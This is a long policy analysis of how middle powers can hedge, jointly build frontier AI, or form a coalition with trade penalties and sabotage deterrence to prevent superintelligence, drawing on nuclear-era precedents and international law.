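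An intelligence explosion might lengthen the lag as well, because the leader's unreleased systems would be doing its research. Followers could use open models to speed up their own research, but these would be weaker. If developers stopped releasing open models, the fallback would stop improving while the frontier advanced. After a year, a four-month lag would grow to 16 months, long enough for four doublings even at the slower pace.

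How much a country would suffer from relying on open models that lag behind the best closed ones depends on what it uses AI for. A model that summarises medical records well enough today will still do so when a better one exists, but cyber defenders have to keep up with attackers. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. A country that relied on open models would not have that time, and an attacker with frontier access would have a head start.

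In the example at the start, faster progress at the frontier might cut the value of the fallback from 4 to 1. Hedging would then beat commitment only if the chance of the patron sharing were below 25%, rather than below 57%.

### Domestic computing capacity

Data centres at home give a country somewhere to run downloaded models and some protection against the price rises and diverted capacity that Leicht warns about. Chatham House advises governments to seek real independence only in defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive public services. Running finished models for those uses takes far less computing power than training a competitor to the best American systems.

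Middle powers that build their own models would still run them on foreign chips. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and industry, and Brookings reports that its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Washington could refuse to license the export of these chips or the next generation. Chips already in place would normally keep working, so a country with a stockpile would have some time to adjust. Brookings recommends that countries buy and store advanced chips together, support chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and develop smaller models that need less computing power.

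Building capacity is also slow. The European Union expects its first AI gigafactory to start operating in about mid-2028, almost two years after it invited bids. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double almost six times in that time.

### Shares in AI companies

Shares in the leading AI companies would protect a country's income. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests that middle powers could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in them. He thinks most of the gains from AI will go to the owners of factories and brands, but if the AI companies keep the gains instead, a country that owns shares in them would still receive some.

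A 5% stake in an AI company valued at $1 trillion would cost $50 billion, and its value would fall if investors lost faith in AI. Ordinary shares also give no right to use the company's models, so Davidson wants access guarantees in return for the money. But a company's guarantee could not override an order from its government, so even a large foreign shareholder would have lost access to Mythos in June.

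The shares would be subject to American law. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. An ally has much less reason than an adversary to fear a freeze, but a government with sole control of superintelligence could nationalise the company or ignore its foreign owners. Shares therefore insure mainly against a future in which AI makes a few companies extremely rich and governments still respect property rights.

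### The threat to turn to China

Davidson considers China the only alternative source of frontier AI. If Washington denied allies the access they needed for their security, he thinks they should sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He concedes that few politicians would discuss this today. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes a milder threat, in which a group of middle powers would respond to American restrictions by switching to open-weight models or European chip designs.

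A middle power that threatens to side with China hopes to get better terms from Washington without having to switch. Washington will believe the threat only if switching would leave the country better off than staying on the current terms. That is doubtful for Japan or Taiwan, because they would be strengthening the state they fear most. Indonesia could turn to China more easily, but Washington would lose less if it did. The countries whose departure would hurt Washington most are therefore among those whose threats are hardest to believe.

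China is also an imperfect substitute for the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models perform about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Chinese companies also rely on American chips, which gives Washington some influence over Chinese AI.

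A country that carried out the threat would trade dependence on Washington for dependence on Beijing. If it held a chokepoint, it would also help China catch up, which would intensify the race. The threat works only while both superpowers are still competing, because once one of them had sole control of superintelligence, the country would have no comparable supplier to turn to.

### Sweden and Japan stop short of the bomb

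States have hedged over a decisive technology before. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite described nuclear hedging as keeping the ability to build nuclear weapons within weeks, or at most a few years, without building them. He argued that governments seldom give up the bomb in a single decision. Hedging lets them postpone the choice, and American pressure and protection often influence their final decision.

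Sweden began nuclear weapons research in 1945. It planned reactors that would run on Swedish uranium and could produce both electricity and plutonium. By the late 1950s the governing Social Democrats were divided over the bomb, so the government allowed research into protection against nuclear weapons, which also preserved much of the knowledge needed to build a bomb. The United States offered reactor technology and enriched fuel on condition that Sweden used them peacefully. These were cheaper than the Swedish designs, and buying them weakened the case for a separate Swedish system. Military leaders also worried that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and wound the programme down.

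Japan kept the option of building nuclear weapons for longer. A Japanese foreign ministry paper of 1969 recommended going without them for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make them. Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but continued to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, officially for use in power stations. At the end of 2023 it owned about 45 tonnes, of which almost nine were in Japan. International inspectors count 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the plutonium in Japan would be enough for about 1,000. Japan also builds large solid-fuel rockets. It has never built a bomb, and inspectors monitor its plutonium.

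Vipin Narang, an American political scientist, explains the difference between the two countries in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). He classes Japan as an "insurance hedger" because it faces serious threats but has a nuclear-armed ally. It can stop short of building a bomb while the American guarantee holds, but it prepares in case the guarantee fails. Sweden had no formal ally and no domestic agreement to build a bomb, so he calls its approach "hard hedging".

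Japan's position is an encouraging precedent for an ally that wants its own AI capacity. Washington knows that Japan could use its plutonium to build a bomb if it lost faith in American protection, which gives Washington a reason to keep that protection convincing. It has other reasons too, including its bases in Japan, so nobody knows how much the plutonium matters. Sweden's experience is more of a warning, because cheap American technology can make a domestic fallback look like a waste of money long before the country needs it.

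Hedging may be less useful with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. A country that was a year away from a simple bomb in 1970 could stay a year away for decades, and the bomb would still deter an attacker once it was built. But AI may improve so quickly that a country that took a year to match today's best system would still be several doublings behind the new frontier.

Hedging can also be dangerous for a country that stronger states regard as an enemy. Iran enriched uranium far beyond the level its power station needed but did not build a weapon. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

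### Trusted by neither side

Critics of hedging, such as Leicht in AI Frontiers, argue that a country with ties to both superpowers will lose access to the best AI systems when it matters most. Leicht expects that if governments come to see AI mainly as a weapon, they will reserve these systems for trusted countries, and middle powers will have to choose a patron. To gain access, a country must be hard to replace and able to prevent leaks. Playing the superpowers against each other works better if they treat AI more like oil and compete for customers.

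The American government already expects loyalty from its partners. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported in August 2026, which told governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings notes that this wording was broad enough to cover middle powers' independent projects with no connection to China. Reuters could not establish whether the department ever sent the letter. In October, Business Standard quoted the department's public position that a trusted partner cannot also take a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision. Chatham House expects a country that mixes American, Chinese and European suppliers to arouse suspicion in all three, especially over defence and critical infrastructure.

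In the opening example, suspicion lowers the value of hedging when the patron shares. If that value falls from 7 to 5 and the fallback is still worth 4, hedging beats commitment only when the chance that the patron shares is below about 44%. If the fallback also falls to 1, the threshold drops to about 17%.

Supporters of hedging can point out that loyalty does not guarantee access either. The June order applied to allies as well as everyone else. The November chip-licensing rule treated Singapore, which had signed the American declaration, no better than Indonesia, which had joined China's AI organisation.

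So far, courting both sides has also brought benefits. Kazakhstan signed a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion, with Nvidia involved, in the same year it joined both groups. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, while the kingdom kept its deal for Nvidia chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks such "swing countries" gain influence because Beijing needs to attract partners, whereas Washington already has a strong network of allies. None of these countries has yet had to ask for a system that its supplier considered decisive in war.

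A country can best answer the critics by hedging in ways that give its patron little reason for distrust. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects Japan to stay close to the United States on chips and security while using cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk work. A country could likewise run downloaded models on its own servers, keep Chinese equipment out of its armed forces and guard American technology. This would give it a fallback without sharing secrets with the other side. The American position might also cover independent projects, so the country would benefit from having something Washington needs.

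This kind of hedging protects a country well against price rises, temporary cut-offs and ordinary political pressure. It would offer little protection if one state had sole control of superintelligence and refused to share it. The country would still have its open models, data centres and shares, but the leading state would be too far ahead for these to help the country resist much.

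## Building a frontier system together

A country that cannot accept staying behind the leader has to own a frontier system. No middle power could afford to build one alone, so the serious proposals are for joint projects.

Anton Leicht set out the most detailed proposal in *The Moonshot* (2026), within days of Washington's June order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. He also advocates trading data centres for access.

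### The premises and their critics

Leicht argues that the best AI systems could give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that allies cannot rely on access to American systems. In his account, officials issued the June order because of domestic cybersecurity worries and barely considered its effect on allies. He also doubts that commercial ties can restrain a president who decides alone while Congress does nothing. If weaker systems are no substitute, a state must own a frontier system or depend on the goodwill of those who do.

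Each premise has its critics. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, thinks the frontier may matter less than Leicht supposes, because AI could split into specialised models and hardware. In that case, a coalition that had spent all its money on one general-purpose model would have made the wrong investment. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a lead of a few months may not matter much in the near term if manufacturers still need two years to turn a discovery into a product.

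Other critics think allies can secure access. Four months before the June order, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should concentrate on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, and should seek contracts for lasting access. After the order, guywj proposed that allies pool their chokepoints to bargain for access. Bargaining would cost far less than building a frontier system, and if it failed, the coalition could still try to build one.

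Brookings, which wants countries to control only the most important layers of their AI, in effect rejects the premise that no fallback is good enough. So do supporters of a "fast follower", a developer that deliberately stays a few months behind the leader. Leicht answers that a fast follower must either do all its own research, which costs almost as much as leading, or learn from the leader's models, which the leader may stop releasing. He also thinks the lag could be closer to 12 months than to four.

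Even if all the premises are true, the coalition still has to finish its system in time and without being stopped. Leicht accepts that some people will read his essay as a plan and others as proof that the plan would never work.

### Who would join

Leicht wants a group of liberal democracies that is rich enough to pay for a frontier system and large enough to withstand American pressure, but close enough politically to stay together.

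| Member | When Leicht expects it to join | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | At the start | The largest economy, industry and public budgets in the group |
| Canada | At the start | Technical talent and sites for data centres |
| Australia | At the start | Sites for data centres |
| Britain | Later, if at all | Technical talent and a capable government |
| Japan and South Korea | Later, if at all | Large economies and strong positions in the chip supply chain |

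He would also offer cooperation to Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand.

Britain, Japan and South Korea would greatly strengthen the coalition, but Leicht doubts they would join. They need American security guarantees and still hope for good access through their own deals with Washington. Joining would also mean relying on the European Union, which he says has repeatedly failed to build what it announced. Washington could tempt Britain away with huge investments in data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks these governments might reconsider after more cut-offs like the one in June, and the coalition could then demand more from them in return for entry.

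To keep members from leaving, Leicht suggests that governments commit most of the money, talent and infrastructure in advance. In the interview he went further, saying they should pay on the first day and never get the money back. The money would fund a company organised like an American AI lab, which would hire engineers from existing labs at very high salaries and use methods that already work. Each government would appoint one official to deal with the company and otherwise leave it alone.

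Leicht doesn't want governments to start the joint project yet. For now, he prefers that allies supply data centres and industrial goods in return for access. He would switch to the joint project if governments showed real interest in paying for it and Washington either blocked such deals or withheld chips even from allied data centres. The American chip-licensing rule of November 2026 covered no country in his proposed coalition, so it doesn't clearly meet his conditions. He expects the project will probably never happen.

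### What it would cost

Leicht estimates that the coalition would spend $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, though he calls this an educated guess. Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest $700 billion or more in 2026, an average of about $140 billion each. The coalition would spend a little less each year than one of these companies does on average. The comparison is rough because the companies also build data centres to serve paying customers, while the coalition would spend mainly on developing its own model.

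The European Union, Canada and Australia together produce about $25 trillion a year, so the project would cost about 0.5% of their output. NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise core defence spending to 3.5% of output by 2035, which is seven times that share. The coalition could afford the project if its members thought their security depended on it.

American labs raise their money from private investors. Leicht expects treasuries would have to fund most of the coalition's project, because private capital markets elsewhere are too shallow. The treasuries would be borrowing for a system that might never earn the money back. He compares the system to a warplane, which governments buy for security without expecting a profit.

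Delay makes the project more expensive because the leaders pull ahead and chips become harder to buy. Leicht estimates that each six months of delay adds at least $100 billion, so by his figures the cost had reached about $600 billion by December 2026.

The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development*, published seven months before Leicht's essay, was more optimistic. It concluded that existing and planned computing capacity in Europe and partner countries would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up with a moving frontier would probably take much more investment. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the European part of the existing and planned capacity at more than €20 billion, while Leicht's much higher figure is the cost of keeping up with the frontier.

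### A cheaper bet on other methods

ECFR proposes a smaller "capability club" of the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund research into different kinds of AI, such as systems for robots, and share access to their computing centres. The proposal rests on the possibility that today's methods will soon reach their limits, or that a new method will make frontier AI much cheaper. ECFR accepts that a new method would still need a lot of computing power to become useful.

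European governments have made several commitments of this kind. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025, which sought public and private money and the backing of 30 leading researchers. On 2 December 2026 they joined Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI).

EFAI will run a non-profit laboratory, which should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the laboratory will study models of the physical world, new ways of training AI, and tools for scientific research. The first phase should have more than €1 billion in resources, well under 1% of Leicht's budget. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time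 and engineering help.

The seven governments are also considering a contribution of 100 million hours of processor time a year, which equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. Leicht thinks a frontier project would need about 3 million chips.

Other European plans are larger but serve many purposes. Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun* describes a joint AI project by 19 member states, 11 of which plan to give state aid to companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that Mistral and ASML will build computing capacity for advanced models. None of these plans funds a laboratory on the scale Leicht describes or includes Canada or Australia.

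Leicht dismisses such research subsidies as badly underfunded and expects results only after American superintelligence is in use. He may be wrong if today's methods stall. But even a breakthrough might not help Europe for long, because American companies could adopt a published method and run it on far more chips. EFAI's founders favour open science and have not yet decided how to license their results.

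### Engineers, chips and time

Talent looks like the easiest obstacle to overcome. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to middle powers. But many of those ties are only a country of birth, so the coalition would still have to hire people away from American companies.

Those engineers would expect to work with AI agents that write code, and the best agents are American. Without American agents, they would work more slowly while the leading labs kept using even better agents internally. Leicht hopes an American company might not take the project seriously and would sell the coalition a few thousand licences, which it would use to build its own agents quickly. The coalition could fall back on open Chinese agents, but he thinks that would make the task even harder.

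Chips are a bigger problem. If each chip drew about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 3 million would need 6 gigawatts, or the output of about six large reactors. The European Union's gigafactories would hold far fewer chips than that. ECFR puts each facility at up to 100,000, so all seven would hold 700,000 at most. They may also lack a suitable user. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, finds that only leading AI labs generate the huge workloads that these centres are meant to attract, and that Europe has just one such lab, Mistral. A joint project would at least use their full capacity.

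The gigafactories will also depend on American suppliers. WAM's *Brussels launches €30 billion plan to build seven AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help winning bidders get chips. Nvidia would probably like another big customer, but Leicht thinks Washington would be reluctant to approve sales to a project that openly aimed to match American AI.

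Location affects how soon the chips could start working. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Germany has the longest timelines and ranks last for competitiveness. Finland and Canada do much better, and would overtake the United States if American projects took a year longer. A coalition that cared about speed would build in Finland or Canada, though German taxpayers might object to funding data centres abroad.

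The coalition also has to catch up with a leader that keeps improving. If it starts 18 months behind and wants to catch up in four years, it has to make five and a half years' worth of progress in that time, which means advancing almost 40% faster than the leader on average. An intelligence explosion would make this much harder.

### Pressure from Washington

The United States could also punish coalition members in ways unrelated to AI. Leicht mentions tariffs, cuts in intelligence sharing and less help for European security, including over Ukraine. No AI policy can protect a country from these, so the coalition would need more bargaining power in general. Washington could also offer individual members a better deal to leave.

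The coalition could best respond by using its position in the chip supply chain. Leicht imagines a trade in which members keep supplying chipmaking equipment only to the United States and its partners, and in return can buy some of the finished chips. If Washington refused, members could limit supply or threaten to sell to China. guywj doubts that one country can achieve much with such a threat, because ASML's monopoly gave Europe almost no influence in earlier export-control negotiations and attracted more American pressure.

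Leicht sees one advantage in Europe's poor record, which is that American officials might expect the project to fail and not bother to stop it until it had the chips. But the coalition would have to raise $500 billion without convincing them that it was serious.

### The French bomb

France built its own nuclear weapons partly because it had stopped trusting the United States. In autumn 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt, alongside Israel, to regain control of the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France. The United States put financial pressure on Britain until Britain stopped fighting, and France could not continue alone. French scientists were already studying a bomb, but after Suez, Guy Mollet's government expanded the programme, although Mollet had earlier opposed a French bomb. France carried out its first nuclear test in the Algerian Sahara on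 13 February 1960.

General Pierre Gallois explained in *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* (1960) how a small arsenal could deter a much stronger state. The attacker compares what it would gain by conquering France with the damage it should expect in return. Suppose the conquest is worth 10, a French counterattack would cause damage of 40, and there is a 50% chance that France could and would launch it. The expected damage is 20, so the attack isn't worth it. This calculation would stay the same even if the attacker's arsenal were a hundred times larger, as long as enough French weapons survived.

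The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, disagreed, and in 1962 he described small independent nuclear forces as "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". The American government later refused to let France's weapons laboratories buy its most powerful computers, though it sold France tanker aircraft that extended the range of its nuclear bombers. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

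This history supports Leicht's view that a determined middle power can build a decisive technology despite American obstruction. Gallois's reasoning is harder to apply to AI. A bomb destroys a city no matter how many bombs the other side has, but a weaker AI may achieve little against a stronger one that can find the weaker one's software flaws and block its attacks. The French bomb was also still useful even though it came almost 15 years after the first American one, while an AI system that arrived 15 months late might not be.

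A late system would still have some value, because members could use it in hospitals, factories and their own cyber defences whatever Washington decided about access. That is a good reason to build one if the leader's advantage stays limited, but a cheaper fallback might do many of the same jobs.

### The project de Gaulle ended

France first tried to share the cost of nuclear weapons. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the French, Italian and West German defence ministers agreed to develop arms together, including nuclear ones. Europeans could see that Soviet missiles would soon reach American cities, and they wondered whether the United States would still risk war to defend Europe. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, so work in France offered it a way to take part.

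In April 1958 the ministers agreed how to pay for a uranium enrichment plant. France and West Germany would each contribute 45% and Italy 10%. Charles de Gaulle returned to power on 1 June and ended the cooperation within weeks because he wanted a purely French nuclear force. France later built its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, which did not reach full production until 1967.

The joint project lasted about seven months before the member best able to continue alone ended it. Leicht worries mostly about Washington luring members away, but a change of government in a member country could do as much harm. Leicht's demand for payment on the first day would help, since de Gaulle was able to leave before the partners had built anything together.

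Advance payment would not stop a host government from seizing the data centres on its territory once the system worked. Unlike an enrichment plant, a trained model can be copied, so the coalition could reduce this danger by giving each member a copy. Each member would still need enough chips to run its copy, and more copies would give spies more chances to steal one.

### A third contender

A joint project might also make the race more dangerous by adding a competitor with a motive to skimp on safety, since a coalition that started far behind would have few other ways to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which adding teams can increase the risk of disaster, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill in deciding who wins.

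Another project also adds a chance of an accident. Suppose every project that reached superintelligence had a 10% chance of losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would lose control would be 19% with two projects and 27% with three. Leicht advises governments to leave the company alone, which might help it move faster but would also make it harder for governments to notice unsafe work.

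Supporters can reply that a third system would make sole control by one state less likely. But this benefit depends on the coalition nearly catching up, which is also when the superpowers would have the most reason to sabotage it.

Members could also bargain with the project by offering to abandon it if the United States and China accepted limits on their own development. The superpowers would concede little as long as they expected the project to fail, so the coalition might have to come dangerously close to building superintelligence before the offer gave it much leverage.

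## A coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence

Some proposals call for middle powers to form a coalition that would use trade, and in extreme cases force, to keep every country from building superintelligence. This would apply to the coalition's own members as well as to the United States and China.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers have the most to gain from such a coalition. It predicts that a race between superpowers would end in victory for one side, loss of control of the AI, or a major war. A superpower might at least win the race. The best a middle power can hope for is that the superpower it allies with wins and then respects its sovereignty, a bet the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

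The argument for a ban is weaker if AI levels off before it can automate AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that middle powers would face other problems in that case, such as losing diplomatic leverage as foreign companies automate their economies. But a country that had joined a ban would have started a damaging quarrel with both superpowers over a danger that never arrived. By joining, a government that trusts its patron to share the benefits of superintelligence would also give up the medical and economic gains it expected.

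Members of a coalition would not have to fear the same outcome. One might worry that nobody could control a superintelligent AI, and another that such an AI would make the American or Chinese government too powerful for anyone to refuse its demands.

### The 2025 proposal

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that could begin without either superpower. Governments would sign first, and the measures would start only once enough of them had joined. This protects early signatories from paying heavy costs while the group is still too small to influence anyone. The agreement would then work as follows:

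1. **Trade restrictions.** Members stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it limits trade in dangerous chemicals with countries outside it.
2. **Rising penalties.** The agreement lists forms of dangerous AI research and attaches a penalty to each. A country that goes further faces tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
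3. **Action by all members at once.** Every member imposes the same penalty when a country crosses a line. This makes the response predictable and spreads any retaliation across the group.
4. **Self-defence.** Members treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to use force against it.

A superpower could escape the penalties by joining and accepting inspections. The import restrictions would hurt members as well, because most of the best AI services are American or Chinese.

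The coalition would aim to change how the superpowers treat each other by putting pressure on them from outside. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the race as supporters of racing see it. Each superpower gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each superpower does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The table adds a penalty that the coalition imposes on any superpower that races.

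| Penalty for racing | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Racing gives 4, holding back 3 | Racing gives 2, holding back 0 | Both race |
| 1.5 | Racing gives 2.5, holding back 3 | Racing gives 0.5, holding back 0 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 2.5 | Racing gives 1.5, holding back 3 | Racing gives −0.5, holding back 0 | Both hold back |

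A moderate penalty doesn't stop a superpower that expects its rival to race, but it makes mutual restraint stable if each can check that the other is holding back. The points only illustrate the order of preferences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves think racing is so dangerous, even for the likely winner, that it is in nobody's interest. If leaders came to share this view, a much smaller penalty would be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise uses game theory to question the assumption that a pause goes against a state's self-interest.

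### Which countries would be enough

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The shares below are based on World Bank figures for 2024, with output at market exchange rates.

| Members | Share of world output | Share of world population | Meets both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
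| European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six plus Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa | 35% | 21% | Yes |

Rich countries can easily meet the output threshold, but they need populous partners. India alone has almost 18% of the world's people. Without India, the coalition would need the support of several large developing countries, most of which have little to do with making AI and would want something in return.

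The European Union and India would be the simplest pair, but together they exceed the output threshold by only about 1% of world output. That is roughly the size of the Dutch economy, so a Dutch refusal could put them below it. Both have also joined Pax Silica, and the US government would probably see the coalition as a competing initiative.

A double threshold can give one country the power to block a treaty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 countries to ratify it, including industrialised ones responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which used this leverage to win European support for joining the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in 2005. The Paris Agreement of 2015 had a similar threshold but took effect in less than a year, partly because the United States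 and China joined early. A coalition without them would probably be more like Kyoto, with India able to hold out for concessions as Russia did.

### What the MIRI draft adds

The middle-power agreement sets penalties but relies on a separate inspection system, such as the one in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a Californian organisation, expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe.

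*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would begin with the United States and China. The two would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and either could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. Other countries would join later, and some might gain seats on the council. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another developer might catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. Even a treaty between the superpowers would therefore need middle powers to join before long.

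The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP; a ban above 10^24 |
| Further training of an older model | A ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Owning AI chips | Declared, inspected sites for any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
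| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and approval from the technical body |
| Research towards superintelligence | Monitoring or a ban, with interviews of researchers and auditors in high-risk organisations |

Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so an uninspected cluster is too slow to be very useful for cheating. The ban also covers training runs well below the frontier. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

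Counting chips would not be enough for long, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take only 10^22. The draft therefore also restricts research. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could track the most important researchers, since the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

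A middle-power coalition could apply these rules to its own members and keep records of the chips and machines they sell, but it would struggle to monitor American and Chinese laboratories. The MIRI draft allows surprise inspections, but only with the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. A coalition without those two countries would have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, so the draft's promise of asylum for whistleblowers would be particularly useful to it.

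Taiwan poses a further difficulty because it makes most AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors visit its nuclear sites.

The two plans could work together, with middle powers pressing the superpowers to adopt MIRI's rules. MIRI expects the superpowers to move gradually from joint declarations and secure communication channels to advance notice of large training runs, and finally to binding limits. It does not explain what would make them start if neither wanted to, beyond hoping for a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist, and that the United States would be giving up its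 lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a voluntary moratorium could last, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think countries will break such a treaty unless they face the threat of force.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a threat called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one superpower's AI project seemed close to giving it a decisive advantage, its rival would sabotage the project, fearing either that it would succeed or that its developers would lose control of the AI. If both governments expect this, neither gains much by trying to dominate the other.

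The possible responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think large AI projects are hard to protect, because even an underground data centre, which could take three to five times as long to build, would be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. They also argue that the standoff would be safer if each side knew what would provoke the other, data centres were far from cities, and inspections helped governments distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

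MAIM might help middle powers even if they did nothing, since it could delay superintelligence and prevent either superpower from gaining sole control. But the United States and China would decide whether to attack, though a wider conflict could hurt middle powers too.

A weaker state making its own threat would have to find the right project, be able to disrupt it and convince the leading state that it was willing to accept the consequences. Some middle powers have capable intelligence services. Israel, for example, reportedly worked with the United States to develop Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. But Israel had a superpower's help against a weaker country. A leading state with much better AI might also find and repair weaknesses faster than a middle power could exploit them.

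Retaliation is the bigger problem. For example, a state might expect a 30% chance of permanently losing its independence, a loss it rates at 100. Sabotage that halved that chance would be worth 15 to the state. If retaliation would do 40 in damage, the state would lose more than it gained by carrying out a threat of sabotage, so the threat would not be credible. If ten coalition members shared the damage equally, each would lose only 4, and carrying out the threat would make sense. However, a superpower could punish just one member, so the others would have to promise compensation and then pay it.

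The United States faced a similar choice when China was close to building a nuclear bomb. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Moscow was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American interest in an attack as evidence that leaders will consider preventive action. The outcome is equally good evidence that leaders will decide against it, because the United States held back despite its overwhelming nuclear superiority over China. A coalition of weaker states would find it harder to convince anyone that it would attack the United States.

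Britain and France could threaten nuclear war, but a leader would struggle to believe that either would risk its own destruction over a training run. It would also be hard to define a line whose crossing justified nuclear war. Middle powers might therefore be believed if they threatened sabotage as a collective, limited response to a project that most coalition members already considered an emergency, but a permanent guarantee by any one of them is much less convincing.

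### Would self-defence be legal?

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The middle-power agreement and the MIRI draft both rely on self-defence, and the MIRI draft cites Article 51. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could appear so quickly, and do so much damage, that states might have to act before it exists.

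Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. The response must also be necessary and proportionate.

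Training a powerful model does not easily pass this test. The country doing it may have no plan to attack anyone, and the danger may be months or years away. Some lawyers would instead ask whether the threatened state had reached its last chance to prevent an attack. This looser test gives the coalition its best legal argument, because a state facing superintelligence might have no later chance to defend itself. But it still requires convincing evidence that an attack is coming.

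Loss of control fits Article 51 even less well, because an accident is not an armed attack. International law sometimes excuses a state for breaking a rule to avoid grave and imminent danger. This excuse does not cover breaches of the most basic rules, which most lawyers think include the ban on aggression.

The closest precedent is also unfavourable. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and claimed self-defence against a future nuclear threat. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Scher and colleagues mention more recent attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for protective action. These attacks show that governments sometimes use force this way, but not that doing so is legal.

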